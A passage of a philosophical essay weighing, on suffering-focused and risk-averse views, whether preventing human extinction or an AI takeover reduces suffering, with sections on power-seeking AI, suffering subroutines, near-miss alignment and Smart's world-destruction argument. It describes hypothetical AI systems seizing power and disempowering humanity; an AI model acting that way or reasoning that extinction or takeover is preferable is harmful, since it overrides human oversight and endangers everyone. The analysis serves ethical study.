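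But many people do not choose by expected value. In Pettigrew's example, a birdwatcher can visit one reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected value, yet it seems reasonable for her to choose the first. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory permits this. It gives the best outcome a weight of *R*(*p*) instead of its probability *p*, where *R* is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If *R*(*p*) is smaller than *p*, good outcomes count for less and worse ones count for more.

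Pettigrew uses *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5. A birdwatcher with this attitude would accept about 35 species for certain in place of a 50% chance of 100, so she is cautious but not extremely so. The long happy future then has a weight of (10⁻⁵)^1.5, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The long miserable future has a weight of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1.5, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The misery counts for nearly five times as much as the happiness, despite being a hundred times less likely. Someone who chose by expected value would have to treat suffering as about 470 times as important as happiness to get the same balance. On these figures, Pettigrew's donor should fund the peaceful end of humanity.

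The result holds for any initial risk of extinction, but it depends on some other assumptions. This donor would prefer to prevent extinction if art, knowledge and other achievements made the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, or if both funds spent enough of their money on making any surviving civilisation happier. Slightly more risk-averse donors would switch only if the changes were larger.

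Pettigrew also answers the objection that risk aversion is a private matter and should not decide the fate of other people. He imagines a climber roped to seven others. If she goes on, they may reach the summit or all suffer serious injuries. Five of the eight would accept the risk and three would not, and he thinks she should turn back. He concludes that when a choice could seriously harm people, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a donor who doesn't mind risk might have to choose as if she did.

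Pettigrew leaves open whether his argument shows that we should hasten extinction or that something is wrong with the total view or with consequentialism, though he expects many readers to draw the second conclusion. Wilkinson mentions several arguments that moral choices should be neutral about risk, and anyone they convince can reject Pettigrew's conclusion without changing their view of happiness. For someone who already counts only suffering, Pettigrew's risk aversion increases the weight of the long miserable future by half, from 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

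## Comparing the outcomes of advanced AI

In Pettigrew's example, humanity dies out within a century, and nothing good or bad happens afterwards. This is a fair description of extinction by asteroid, but extinction by artificial intelligence may be different. Suppose a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, killed everyone because they stood in the way of one of its goals. It would still have that goal afterwards, and could go on collecting energy and raw materials, first on Earth and then around other stars. Some of the machines it built might be able to suffer.

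So someone who wants to minimise suffering can't decide whether to prevent such a catastrophe just by comparing a human future with an empty one.

### When preventing a takeover reduces suffering

Let *H* be the expected suffering in a future run by humans or their descendants, and *U* the expected suffering in a future run by an AI that nobody controls. A future in which nothing from Earth expands into space counts as 0. This is an approximation, but suffering on one planet would be comparatively small. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) point out in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that nearly all expected future beings live in scenarios where humans or their successors settle space.

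Suppose that an AI which has wiped out humanity goes on to expand with probability *q*, and otherwise breaks down or stops. The expected suffering after the catastrophe is then *q* × *U*. If somebody prevents the catastrophe, it is *H*. On the suffering-only view, prevention makes things better only if

*H* < *q* × *U*.

If *H* = 10 and *U* = 20, the break-even point is *q* = 0.5. At *q* = 0.9, the catastrophe leads to 18 units of suffering, so preventing it reduces suffering by 8 units. At *q* = 0.4, the catastrophe leads to 8 units, so preventing it adds 2. If an AI-run future contained less suffering than a human-run one, prevention would add suffering at any value of *q*. An asteroid leaves no AI behind, so preventing its impact adds *H* units of suffering unless someone else would have settled the same region of space.

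*q* is the probability that an AI expands after AI has killed everyone, not the probability that AI kills everyone, and it depends on how the catastrophe happens. If terrorists used an AI model to design a virus that killed everybody, there might be no system left that could keep a power station running, so that case is close to the asteroid case. If an AI took over in order to acquire resources, *q* would be much higher, because the AI would have the same reason to acquire more afterwards. An AI that took permanent control but left humanity alive on Earth would also produce *U*, so someone who counts only suffering should care more about the takeover than about the extinction.

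The probability of a takeover affects how much is at stake, but not whether prevention is good. Cutting that probability by one percentage point reduces suffering by 0.08 units at *q* = 0.9, but increases it by 0.02 units at *q* = 0.4.

### How likely a takeover is

Researchers disagree about how likely advanced AI is to take power from humanity. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all leading figures in the field, have expressed serious concern, and many of their colleagues express sympathy for it in surveys. A well-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has six steps: (1) by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some unsafe ones will seek power over people; (5) this will grow until humanity has lost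 all power; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Giving each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, yields a total of about 26%, while giving each 60% yields about 5%. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the middle of the argument, which relies on the claim that power helps with almost any goal. He accepts the claim, but observes that money would help him with many of his goals and he still wouldn't rob a bank. An AI that finds power useful may likewise care too much about other things to disempower humanity for it. In his view, neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems on the subject rule this out. He also reports that the language model GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. That is weak evidence about AI agents, since a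 system may give the right answer in conversation and act differently during a long task. His main criticism doesn't depend on this example, but it leaves open how likely a takeover is, because it shows only that the argument for one is incomplete.

Even if Thorstad is right, *q* could be high. Perhaps few AI systems would pursue power that far, but one that had already overthrown humanity would be among them.

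Thorstad notes in passing that people who share Narveson's or Frick's view of new lives might reject Carlsmith's last step. Either view could remove the loss of happy lives from the case against a takeover, but it doesn't remove *U*.

### Why an AI-run future might contain suffering

A world of machines with no interest in hurting anyone could still contain much suffering. Sotala and Gloor (2017) explain this most fully in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, where they argue that s-risks are about as severe and as probable as extinction risks. They list ways such suffering could come about but don't put a number on its probability.

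A superintelligence might need billions of robots or internal programs to work for it. Pain seems to have evolved because it steers behaviour, and it may be the simplest thing that does so. If the workers that could feel pain were the most efficient, an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to avoid building them. People in the field call such programs suffering subroutines.

An AI could design its workers to feel little or no pleasure. Sotala and Gloor use the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's suggestion that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones lead us to play and explore, which builds skills and friendships over time. An AI that supplied its workers with everything they needed might have a use for their fear but not for their joy, so they could suffer a lot and feel almost no happiness.

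Another possibility is what Bostrom calls mind crime. An AI might study human psychology by simulating people in enough detail for them to be conscious, putting them in various situations and then deleting them. It might also simulate the history of life on Earth, perhaps to estimate how often intelligent species arise, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals many times. The AI could also create suffering minds, or threaten to, in order to extort something from another agent that cares about them.

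All of this is speculative. Animals evolved to feel pain, which helps control their behavior, but a superintelligent engineer might find a better way to control a robot. The amount of suffering also depends heavily on whether digital minds can feel anything. Sotala and Gloor treat this as a major uncertainty, since an AI is more likely to create suffering by accident if simple programs can suffer than if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness.

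Doubts about digital minds reduce *U* more than *H*, because a human-run future would also contain humans and animals. Suppose that 2 of the 10 units in *H* belong to biological beings and the other 8 to digital minds, while all 20 units in *U* belong to digital minds. These figures assume that digital minds can suffer. If the probability of this is *s*, *H* falls to 2 + 8*s*, and at *q* = 0.9 the suffering after a takeover falls to 18*s*. Prevention then reduces suffering only if *s* is more than 20%. Gloor, in his 2018 analysis of priorities for people who mainly want to prevent bad outcomes, thinks a probability of 5% or less would be hard to defend, since most philosophers of mind believe that digital minds could be conscious. That still leaves a range between 5% and 20% in which, on these numbers, preventing a takeover would do harm. (Gloor adds that an AI might make use of whatever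 materials can support consciousness, even if computers can't.)

### Whether humans would cause less suffering

Humans have an obvious advantage over an indifferent AI because most of them dislike suffering. A superintelligence that shared this attitude could prevent a great deal of suffering, which is the "cure" in Sotala and Gloor's title. Gloor suggests that such an AI would run fewer or less detailed simulations, and would accept slightly less efficient robots if they were happy most of the time. It might also gain enough control to stop everyone else from causing suffering.

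People cause most of the suffering they want cured. Advances in seafaring made the transatlantic slave trade possible, and modern agriculture led to factory farming. In the future, people might create computer games with conscious characters for players to hurt. Competition could be just as harmful as cruelty. If anxious or unhappy digital workers were more productive than contented ones, firms that used contented ones might go out of business, even if nobody liked the result.

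The essayist Ben West is more hopeful. Sotala and Gloor cite his view that people are lazy rather than evil, and keep animals in terrible conditions because that is the cheapest way to produce meat. If so, factory farming may disappear when there is a cheaper alternative. But laziness will lead people to treat digital minds well only if doing so is also cheap.

Humans might also create many more minds than an indifferent AI would, because they value conscious life. Gloor mentions nature simulations that people run for their beauty without thinking to protect the animals inside. Anthony DiGiovanni (2021), drawing on an essay by Brian Tomasik, very tentatively judged it plausible that an uncontrolled AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, considers the comparison extremely unclear.

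A suffering-only view may therefore not favour preventing a takeover. The figures of 10 and 20 rest on the assumption that an AI would cause twice as much suffering as humans. If DiGiovanni's guess is right, *U* is instead a little less than *H*, and prevention adds suffering even if the AI is certain to expand. The case for *U* being larger depends on humans using their power to limit suffering, and their treatment of animals so far gives reason to doubt that they will.

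### An AI that is almost right

Making an AI share human values is called alignment. Tomasik has warned that an AI that was almost aligned could be worse than one that was not aligned at all. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no use for minds except as tools, but one designed to fill the universe with happy people would create minds on purpose, and a mistake in its design could make their lives terrible. Sotala and Gloor discuss the same danger as "flawed realization".

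In one of their examples, an AI that learned human values from the historical record might give too much weight to attitudes like those of some people in Victorian London, who opposed giving women anaesthetics during childbirth. They thought the risk that the drugs would cause improper dreams mattered more than the pain. The AI might also pick up the human taste for harsh punishment.

If an AI contains an accurate description *V* of everything people value and has the goal of maximising it, a sign error could make it maximise −*V* instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that designers avoid this by never giving an AI a complete description of human values. Reversing the goals of an AI without that description would probably still be disastrous, but the AI would lack the information to work out what people consider worse than death.

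A near miss can also come from a goal that many philosophers accept. An AI with classical utilitarian goals might take Bostrom's figures for the value lost through delay literally and send out robots that suffer, because designing happier ones would take too long.

Gloor thinks that most near misses would probably involve no more suffering than an indifferent AI would cause. The concern is about a few that are far worse. To see how much a few can matter, suppose that *H* = 10 is an average, with a 95% chance of 5 units of suffering and a 5% chance of a near miss that involves 105:

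0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 105 = 10

More than half of the expected suffering comes from the near miss. If careless alignment work doubled the chance of a near miss to 10%, *H* would rise to 15, and preventing a takeover would reduce suffering only if *q* was above 0.75. At 15%, *H* would be 20, the same as *U*, and prevention could no longer reduce suffering.

On the suffering-only view, alignment research therefore matters both because it makes an uncontrolled AI less likely and because it changes what we get instead. Gloor concludes that the research is roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they take great care to avoid them. Judging by the numbers above, "roughly neutral" could easily be negative, since a few percentage points are enough to change the sign.

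Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simple fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. It seems much easier to find a goal that avoids creating terrible futures than one that creates a wonderful future. However, reducing suffering would be a poor fallback goal, because a rival AI could then get its way by threatening to create suffering. Gloor also recommends AI systems that let people correct them, which would give us more time to notice a mistake. He suggests building systems with limited effects on the world at first, and using them to keep the world stable while people decide what to do next.

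### Other civilisations and wild animals

If humanity disappears and no AI replaces it, another species might eventually settle the same part of space. Let *p* be the probability of this and *X* the suffering that the other species would cause there. Saving humanity from an asteroid then reduces suffering only if *H*, the suffering that humanity would cause, is less than *p* × *X*. If *p* is 0.3 and *H* is 10, *X* has to be more than about 33.

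In DiGiovanni's version of the condition, the other species would have to be more than 1/*p* times worse than us. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect settlement by others to be significantly worse than settlement by our descendants. DiGiovanni replies that we have observed only one species that might settle space, and that its record includes both factory farming and a growing concern for strangers. Others would also start later, since a new intelligent species on Earth would probably need millions of years to evolve, and aliens might arrive billions of years from now. By then, less of the universe would be within reach, so *X* would be smaller even if they were no kinder than us.

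Other civilisations make the biggest difference when the original comparison is close. At *q* = 0.4, a takeover led to 8 units of suffering and preventing it led to 10. But in the 60% of cases where the AI doesn't expand, another civilisation might. If *p* is 0.3 and *X* is 15, this adds 0.6 × 0.3 × 15 = 2.7 units. That raises the total after a takeover to 10.7, so preventing it now reduces suffering.

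Our descendants might also rescue beings on other planets who are already suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that our descendants would spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims that we would endorse on reflection as on the opposite. With this ratio, they find that a spacefaring humanity would relieve more suffering than it created. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio is 10 at most, because civilisations that spread widely probably like to create new life and may think they are helping by doing so. This change reverses the result if the other inputs stay the same. Neither figure comes from data, so it is hard to put much trust in a conclusion that depends on which is closer.

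Wild animals are another reason for people who care about suffering to want humanity to survive. If we died out, animals on Earth would go on starving and being eaten, whereas humans might one day help them. DiGiovanni replies that if there is a one-in-a-million chance that our descendants spread wildlife, real or simulated, on the scale of a million Earths, this adds one Earth's worth of wild animal suffering in expectation. That would cancel out even the complete elimination of such suffering here.

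### Four views of extinction risk

The four main contributions to the debate about reducing extinction risk differ on the value of happy lives and on what the future will contain.

| | Can happy lives make up for suffering? | What will the future be like? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brauner and Grosse-Holz | Yes | Probably good | Reducing extinction risk does good in expectation |
| Gloor | Little or not at all, on the views he examines | Probably good if happiness counts about as much as suffering | Unpromising in general, but AI alignment is probably positive |
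| DiGiovanni | Not for extreme suffering, on the views he defends | Worse than Brauner and Grosse-Holz think | Not robustly positive |
| Anthis | Yes | Not highly positive, and perhaps bad | Improve the quality of the future first |

Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that adding beings with positive welfare is good. Their main empirical argument is that our descendants will have better information and more time to think about ethics than we do, so they will tend to want what we would want on reflection, and will have the technology to bring it about. They conclude from this that reducing extinction risk is "robustly positive", but only for risks from causes other than AI. They also point out that such work usually prevents smaller catastrophes and encourages international cooperation, which someone with an asymmetric view can welcome.

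DiGiovanni disputes the assumption about value with his Perfection Dominance Principle. According to this principle, a world where everyone is extremely happy and nobody suffers is no worse than any world with a vast number of beings in pure agony, whoever else lives there. The total view violates the principle because it implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion. But the principle mainly compares inhabited worlds. To conclude that a world with no people would be better than one with a mixture of bliss and agony, he needs a further premise, such as a lexical threshold, which he also thinks is plausible.

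His empirical argument should also worry people who reject thresholds. Many longtermists believe that a very good future has to combine many things, perhaps including love, freedom, knowledge and variety. Pain alone is enough to make a future terrible. If so, most futures that fall short of the ideal could contain a lot of what is bad and very little of what is good, even if nobody intends harm.

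Anthis holds the total view and still doubts that the future will be very good. His essay lists and weights arguments on each side. When he combines the weights by different methods, the future comes out as highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. These figures summarise his own judgements and are not the probability of a bad future. The most worrying argument on his list is that past moral progress has mostly benefited beings who were like us or could stand up for themselves, but in the long run most minds might be small, strange and powerless.

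Gloor's position is nearly the opposite of Anthis's. Gloor agrees that the future is probably good by the standards of people who weigh happiness and suffering about equally. He roughly guesses that someone's priorities change only if they consider preventing the most extreme suffering about 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as important as creating the most extreme happiness. Showing that the future will be mostly happy would therefore remove most of Anthis's doubts, but it would not change Gloor's conclusions about views that give suffering far more weight than happiness.

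Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, who later critiqued Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case, also describe why reducing extinction risk could be negative in expectation. On the suffering-only view, our descendants' kindness matters only because it affects how much suffering they cause or relieve.

### Disasters that humanity would survive

Pandemics and nuclear wars are much more likely to destroy civilisation than to kill everyone. Gloor thinks that large catastrophes of this kind have roughly an 80% to 93% chance of merely delaying the settlement of space. The survivors would have domesticated crops and already-mined metals, and a delay of even thousands of years is trivial on this timescale.

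The same inequality applies here, with the rebuilt civilisation in place of the AI. If that civilisation would cause suffering *R* and the chance of recovery is 80%, preventing the catastrophe reduces suffering only if *H* < 0.8 × *R*, so the rebuilt civilisation would have to cause more than 25% more suffering than ours. If the chance of recovery is 93%, it would have to cause about 8% more.

That is not a demanding condition. A society that grew out of a nuclear war might well be more violent or less trusting, and might build its own AI in worse circumstances. Gloor thinks it would more likely than not be worse than ours. He still leans towards thinking that avoiding this worse society doesn't make up for the greater chance of settling space if the war is prevented, though he says the question is hard to assess. A difference of 8% to 25% would settle it, and nobody can estimate the difference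 that precisely, so it is unclear whether preventing these disasters is good on the suffering-only view. Helping humanity to rebuild after a collapse looks more clearly bad on that view, because it makes settling space more likely, and in worse conditions. Even this can depend on the kind of help. Emergency food supplies, for example, might let survivors rebuild from a stronger position instead of making recovery more likely.

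### A ranking on the suffering-only view

The running example gives a ranking of these projects. It uses the earlier near-miss figures, a *q* of 0.9 and a *U* of 20. It also assumes an 85% chance of recovery from a global catastrophe and 11 units of suffering in the rebuilt civilisation. Each row shows the effect of a project that improves the relevant probability by one percentage point.

| Project | Change in expected suffering | What would reverse the result |
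|---|---|---|
| Preventing the worst near misses | −1 | The precautions backfire, for instance by inviting threats |
| Preventing an AI takeover | −0.08 | *H* is greater than *q* × *U* |
| Preventing a catastrophe that humanity might survive | +0.0065 | The rebuilt civilisation would cause over 18% more suffering |
| Preventing extinction by asteroid | +0.1 | Another species would probably replace us and be much worse |
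| Helping humanity recover from a collapse | +0.11 | The help mainly leads to a better recovery, not a likelier one |

The order of the first two rows reflects an assumption that the worst near misses are extremely bad. One risk may also be far harder to reduce by a percentage point than another. But Gloor gives a general reason to start with the worst outcomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is now, and a 10% chance that suffering spreads across the galaxies. Reducing the second chance by one percentage point would prevent far more suffering than turning every future of the first kind into a paradise.

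Work on conflict between AI systems belongs near the top for the same reason. In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk asks why artificial agents might fail to cooperate even when they would all gain from it. If this research made threats less likely to arise or succeed, it could reduce suffering in both human-run and AI-run futures, so its value would depend less on which is worse. Gloor also ranks AI policy highly, especially efforts to prevent a race between developers, since a race makes both takeovers and careless alignment more likely.

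Changing people's values is another option. Tomasik (2013), in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, has mixed feelings about reducing extinction risk because he thinks settling space could lead to astronomical suffering. He argues that people's values are more neglected than humanity's survival and probably easier to influence. Anthis favours persuading people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, including digital minds. If this worked, it would lower *H* directly and also make preventing a takeover look better. Its main weakness is that the concern has to last until people build the systems that determine the future, and then influence how they build them.

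The second row of the table is the least certain. Preventing a takeover would move to the harmful half of the table if an uncontrolled AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans (as DiGiovanni tentatively suggests), if digital minds almost certainly can't suffer, or if an AI that had destroyed humanity would probably break down soon afterwards. Evidence that future societies will protect digital minds would strengthen the case for preventing a takeover. A good early sign would be a law against creating programs that suffer, passed before anyone had a strong commercial reason to create them.

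## Whether these views favour extinction

In the example above, stopping an asteroid did harm on the suffering-only view, because humanity would survive and might settle space. Many philosophers think any view that implies this must be wrong, however the future turns out. R. N. Smart published the best-known version of this objection in 1958.

### Smart's weapon

Smart imagines a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive today would otherwise suffer at some point, even if only from toothache. Killing them would prevent this suffering and cause none, so a negative utilitarian should approve of whoever uses the weapon. Smart calls this person "the saviour of mankind". Three years earlier, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same difficulty for his own theory, which holds that good things cannot make up for some evils.

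Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, and Mogensen point out that killing all humans minimises human suffering, but a negative utilitarian cares about all suffering. Most of the beings that can suffer are animals, and a pandemic that killed every human would probably leave most other species alive. Strictly, then, Smart's argument supports only ending all sentient life, and even that might not be enough, since beings that suffer could evolve again. Whether human extinction would reduce suffering depends on the earlier questions about wild animals, other civilisations and what an AI would do afterwards.

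This correction matters in practice, but it does little to make negative utilitarianism more attractive. People who find it absurd to prefer a lifeless planet are unlikely to be reassured that the weapon would have to kill animals as well as humans. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) instead changes the theory, replacing its usual hedonistic account of value with one based on needs, including the need not to suffer, so that negative utilitarians no longer have a duty to end all sentient life. The procreation asymmetry avoids this problem because it doesn't rank an empty world above a mostly happy one.

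### Killing everyone and replacing them

Knutsson's main reply is that traditional utilitarians have a similar problem. The figures below are invented and cover everything that happens from now on, and the killing is painless.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and create happier successors | 200 | 50 | 150 |

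A negative utilitarian has to choose the second option. A traditional utilitarian has to choose the third, which the negative utilitarian considers the worst because it contains the most suffering. Dale Jamieson described the replacement argument in 1984, but according to Knutsson, philosophers have barely mentioned it since, while they have kept citing Smart's argument. In another of Knutsson's cases, someone could kill the inhabitants of a paradise that contains no suffering and replace them with slightly happier ones. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right.

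Utilitarians of either kind can reply that such a situation will never arise. Knutsson doubts that this helps one side more than the other. Killing everyone without leaving successors would be extremely difficult, and AI, which he considers one of the more feasible causes of extinction, might create vast numbers of new minds. Utilitarians can also say that a good person would develop a character incapable of killing everyone. But she would still believe that the killing was right if it had the best results, and Knutsson adds that it might then be best for at least one powerful leader to be prepared to do it.

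He thinks negative utilitarians even have a slight advantage, because killing to prevent something worse is one of the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples include putting down an injured animal and shooting someone who is about to commit murder. These are poor comparisons for Smart's weapon, because the animal benefits from being killed and the would-be murderer is responsible for the danger. Most of the weapon's victims would be threatening nobody and would want to go on living. A closer comparison is killing a healthy stranger to spare other people pain, which very few people would accept.

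Still, both views could justify killing everyone, so anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism for that reason should also reject traditional utilitarianism.

Knutsson's parallel between negative and traditional utilitarianism holds less well for the value of outcomes. Imagine that nobody is killed, and the people in a paradise die of old age and leave it to slightly happier successors. Few people would object to calling this an improvement. The traditional utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Knutsson quotes, has written warmly of humans one day making way for blissful robots. Now imagine that the people in the paradise have no successors, and the only gain is that one future pinprick is prevented. Many people who would accept the first change would find it absurd to call the second an improvement. Knutsson deliberately leaves this aside because his paper is about killing. A traditional utilitarian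 can therefore accept his whole argument and still reject negative utilitarianism for how it ranks outcomes.

### Crisp's asteroid

Some philosophers think the ranking might be correct. In *Pessimism about the Future*, Roger Crisp imagines an asteroid that would immediately destroy all sentient life on Earth and release gases that prevented it from ever evolving again. This closes the gap in Smart's argument, at least for one planet. In Crisp's terms, optimists think the collision would be bad overall, and pessimists think it would be good. He claims only that pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism or agnosticism, not that it is right.

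His argument uses a lexical threshold. His example is an hour of torture by electric shock, including the terror, humiliation and despair. He finds it as reasonable to believe that no amount of pleasure could make up for this hour as to believe that some amount could, even if we add friendship, knowledge and great art to the pleasure. Earth's future will probably contain a great many such hours, and the pessimist can prefer the asteroid if it contains even one.

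The familiar objection from a sequence of slightly milder pains also applies here, with an hour of a sore fingernail at the mild end. Crisp answers that we can know a completely smooth head is bald without knowing how many hairs a person must lose to become bald. That is a fair reply to anyone who asks where the threshold is. But the threshold is hard to believe because it makes a few extra volts matter more than any amount of happiness, and Crisp's reply doesn't explain why they should.

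A less familiar objection involves an enormously long and happy life with an hour of torture spread across it as 3,600 separate seconds. Choosing immediate death over such a life because of an occasional terrible second would seem a mistake. Crisp offers the pessimist two replies. One is that the scattered seconds are as bad as the continuous hour. The other is that much of the badness of torture lies in dread and despair, which take time to develop. The second reply is more convincing, but it is incompatible with the first because it implies that the scattered seconds are less bad than the hour.

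Crisp also doubts that most of us can judge. Few people have experienced torture, and those who have known extreme pain often can't recall what it was like. Harriet Martineau, who had a painful tumour, wrote in 1844 that she could remember having been in pain but not how it felt. Crisp suggests that torture survivors might be more likely than others to accept his threshold, and people undergoing torture more likely still, though he admits that nobody has tested this. I would put little weight on what people believe during torture, because they might also agree to have a stranger tortured in their place, and we wouldn't take that as evidence of which outcome was better. Martineau's point is more troubling, because it gives us a reason to distrust anyone who is confident that the happiness is worth the suffering.

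Crisp concedes in a note that some experience might be good enough to outweigh any amount of suffering, and that optimism based on this idea would be no less reasonable than his pessimism. His argument therefore gives an undecided person a reason to take pessimism seriously, but not to prefer it to optimism.

### The last generation

In Crisp's story, the alternative to extinction is a future of unspecified length. Handfield's *A good exit* starts from the fact that our species can't last forever, because the stars will eventually burn out. Some generation has to be the last, so the only choice is between earlier and later extinction.

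Handfield thinks the strongest reason to delay comes from the people who would otherwise be last. He draws on James Lenman and on Samuel Scheffler, who argues that many things we value, such as research or a political movement, depend for their value on people continuing them after our deaths. Handfield writes the wellbeing of generation *i*, in a history with *n* generations, as

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*).

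Here *p*ᵢ stands for the goods a generation produces and enjoys by itself, and *s*ᵢ(*n*) for the goods it gets from what later generations do with its projects.

Suppose the present generation has private goods worth 10 and would gain another 4 from having successors. If the successors' private goods would be worth 6, there is no conflict. If they would be worth −20 because the Earth has become barely habitable, the present generation can gain the extra 4 only by creating people with wretched lives. Handfield believes that such a conflict is almost certain to arise if humanity lasts long enough, and he calls it tragic.

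He finds little value in a long history for its own sake. He sees no reason to prefer that the same number of people live equally good lives over a long period rather than a short one. Art would decay without us, but he doubts that preserving the contents of the Uffizi Gallery for longer, with nobody left to see them, would make up for one person getting a painful kick in the shins.

Handfield assumes, for the sake of argument, that good lives add value to the world. He notes that the future is already grim in the relevant sense on a view such as negative utilitarianism. A negative utilitarian therefore faces today the conflict that Handfield expects in the distant future.

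The last generation's loss also counts differently on different views. Antifrustrationists think it is bad when projects come to nothing, whoever had them, so delaying extinction only passes the frustration on to later people, and makes it worse if there are more of them. Supporters of the procreation asymmetry think the loss doesn't count against creating those people, who would not otherwise have existed, if their lives are worth living even with it. The present generation then still has its reason to want successors.

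Handfield's sacrifice consists in having no descendants, which a generation could do without killing anyone. An AI catastrophe would be very different.

### A better outcome that nobody may bring about

A person may think that a lifeless Earth would be better than ours and still believe that she ought to deflect Crisp's asteroid. Another may think it permissible to let the asteroid hit but wrong to launch one. Only a theory that requires us always to produce the best outcome leads directly from the belief that a lifeless Earth would be better to the use of Smart's weapon. Negative utilitarianism, as Knutsson defines it, is such a theory, but tranquilism, antifrustrationism and the procreation asymmetry, as theories of value, are not. The distinction between which outcome is better and what we ought to do also applies to Pettigrew's argument from risk aversion.

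Crisp thinks it is not unreasonable to let the asteroid hit, even for someone who believes in duties to family and friends. He suspects that our reluctance comes partly from a bias towards whatever already exists, and tests this by asking whether we would allow a new world with billions of excruciating lives and billions of excellent ones. Many people would rather prevent it. But the asteroid would kill people who have plans and want to live, while preventing the new world would kill nobody. Someone who treats the two cases differently may be responding to this difference rather than showing a bias towards what already exists.

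Gloor allows "other, stronger reasons" to override tranquilism's ranking of an empty world. One such reason is that existing people have goals, which he thinks matter at least for the sake of cooperation with people who have other values, and perhaps in their own right.

A prohibition on killing would also count against causing extinction. It doesn't depend on future happiness, since it is wrong to murder a lonely and unhappy person who wants to live. It applies most directly to people who build or release a dangerous AI system, because they would be imposing the risk on everyone else. Driving also imposes small risks on others, but a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and those exposed to it have not agreed to it.

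Unlike the value of future lives, the strength of this prohibition on killing doesn't depend on the galaxy's estimated future population. It can therefore rule out causing extinction even for someone who thinks the far future will be terrible. It is less useful to a donor choosing between charities, because a duty not to kill doesn't require preventing as many killings as possible.

### What people now alive would lose

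The loss to existing people is easier to estimate. Reducing the risk that AI kills everyone by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. At $4,000 per life, the figure used earlier for bednets, saving that many people would cost $320 billion. If each has 40 years left, it comes to 3.2 billion years of life, and at $100 per year the cost is again $320 billion. (No bednet programme could spend that much so well, so these are only prices for comparison.)

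On these figures, spending up to $320 billion to reduce the risk by one percentage point would do at least as much good as giving the same amount to a very effective health charity, even without counting future people. A reduction of one in a million would be worth $32 million. Anyone who values the lives of existing people in the usual way therefore has a strong reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, provided that somebody can noticeably reduce its probability.

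The suffering-only view doesn't value lives in this way. If the rest of a typical life contains 8 units of suffering, and a catastrophe kills people quickly with 1 unit each, they suffer 7 units less than if they had lived. If it kills them slowly through hunger and disease, with 20 units each, they suffer 12 more. The suffering in the catastrophe always counts on this view, but it is a reason to prefer survival only if it exceeds the suffering in the rest of people's lives. Fear beforehand and the grief of those who die last would add to the catastrophe's total. None of this applies to Smart's case, in which death is instant and painless.

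Fehige's view gives much more weight to people's deaths, because nearly everyone wants to go on living and parents want their children to grow up. Many people also want humanity to continue after them. The catastrophe would frustrate these wishes even if nobody saw it coming. Handfield likewise reads Scheffler as saying that we need to have successors, not merely to believe that we will.

All these reasons are small compared with the far future. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the same one-point reduction saves 10²² future lives, which is 125 trillion times the 80 million. Even on their restricted estimate, it saves 12,500 times the 80 million. If the far future is bad and equally large, it outweighs the people alive now by the same margins.

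This limits the force of Gloor's statement. If a tranquilist adds up every future craving and includes people's goals in the same sum, the goals of eight billion people fall far short of outweighing 10²⁴ lives at −5 each. The goals can override tranquilism only if they restrict what we may do to people, or if the tranquilist rejects the rule that gave the cravings such a large total. Gloor doesn't specify how the two kinds of reasons combine.

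### Valuing humanity itself

Johann Frick gives a different reason to prevent extinction, one that doesn't depend on anyone's welfare, present or future. He argues that humanity is valuable in itself because of its intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that if we recognise something as valuable, we will care whether it continues to exist. This explains why people want humanity to go on for a long time but don't want as many people as possible to be alive at once.

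Frick's argument belongs to a tradition that the philosopher G. A. Cohen called conservatism. A conservative in this sense has reason to keep a valuable thing, such as an old church, even if she could replace it with something better. She could likewise regret the loss of humanity even if the AI systems that replaced it were wiser and happier.

Mogensen thinks the argument supports survival less than it seems to. One difficulty is greedy neutrality, since adding future people might cancel this value along with others. Another is that Cohen would conserve only things that are valuable on the whole, which excludes unjust institutions even if they have some good features. If our survival would cause so much suffering that a total utilitarian would prefer extinction, that is strong evidence that humanity isn't valuable on the whole. Mogensen cites Robert Nozick, who wrote that after the Holocaust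 the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Conservatives also have reason to regret the loss of the species that humans are driving to extinction.

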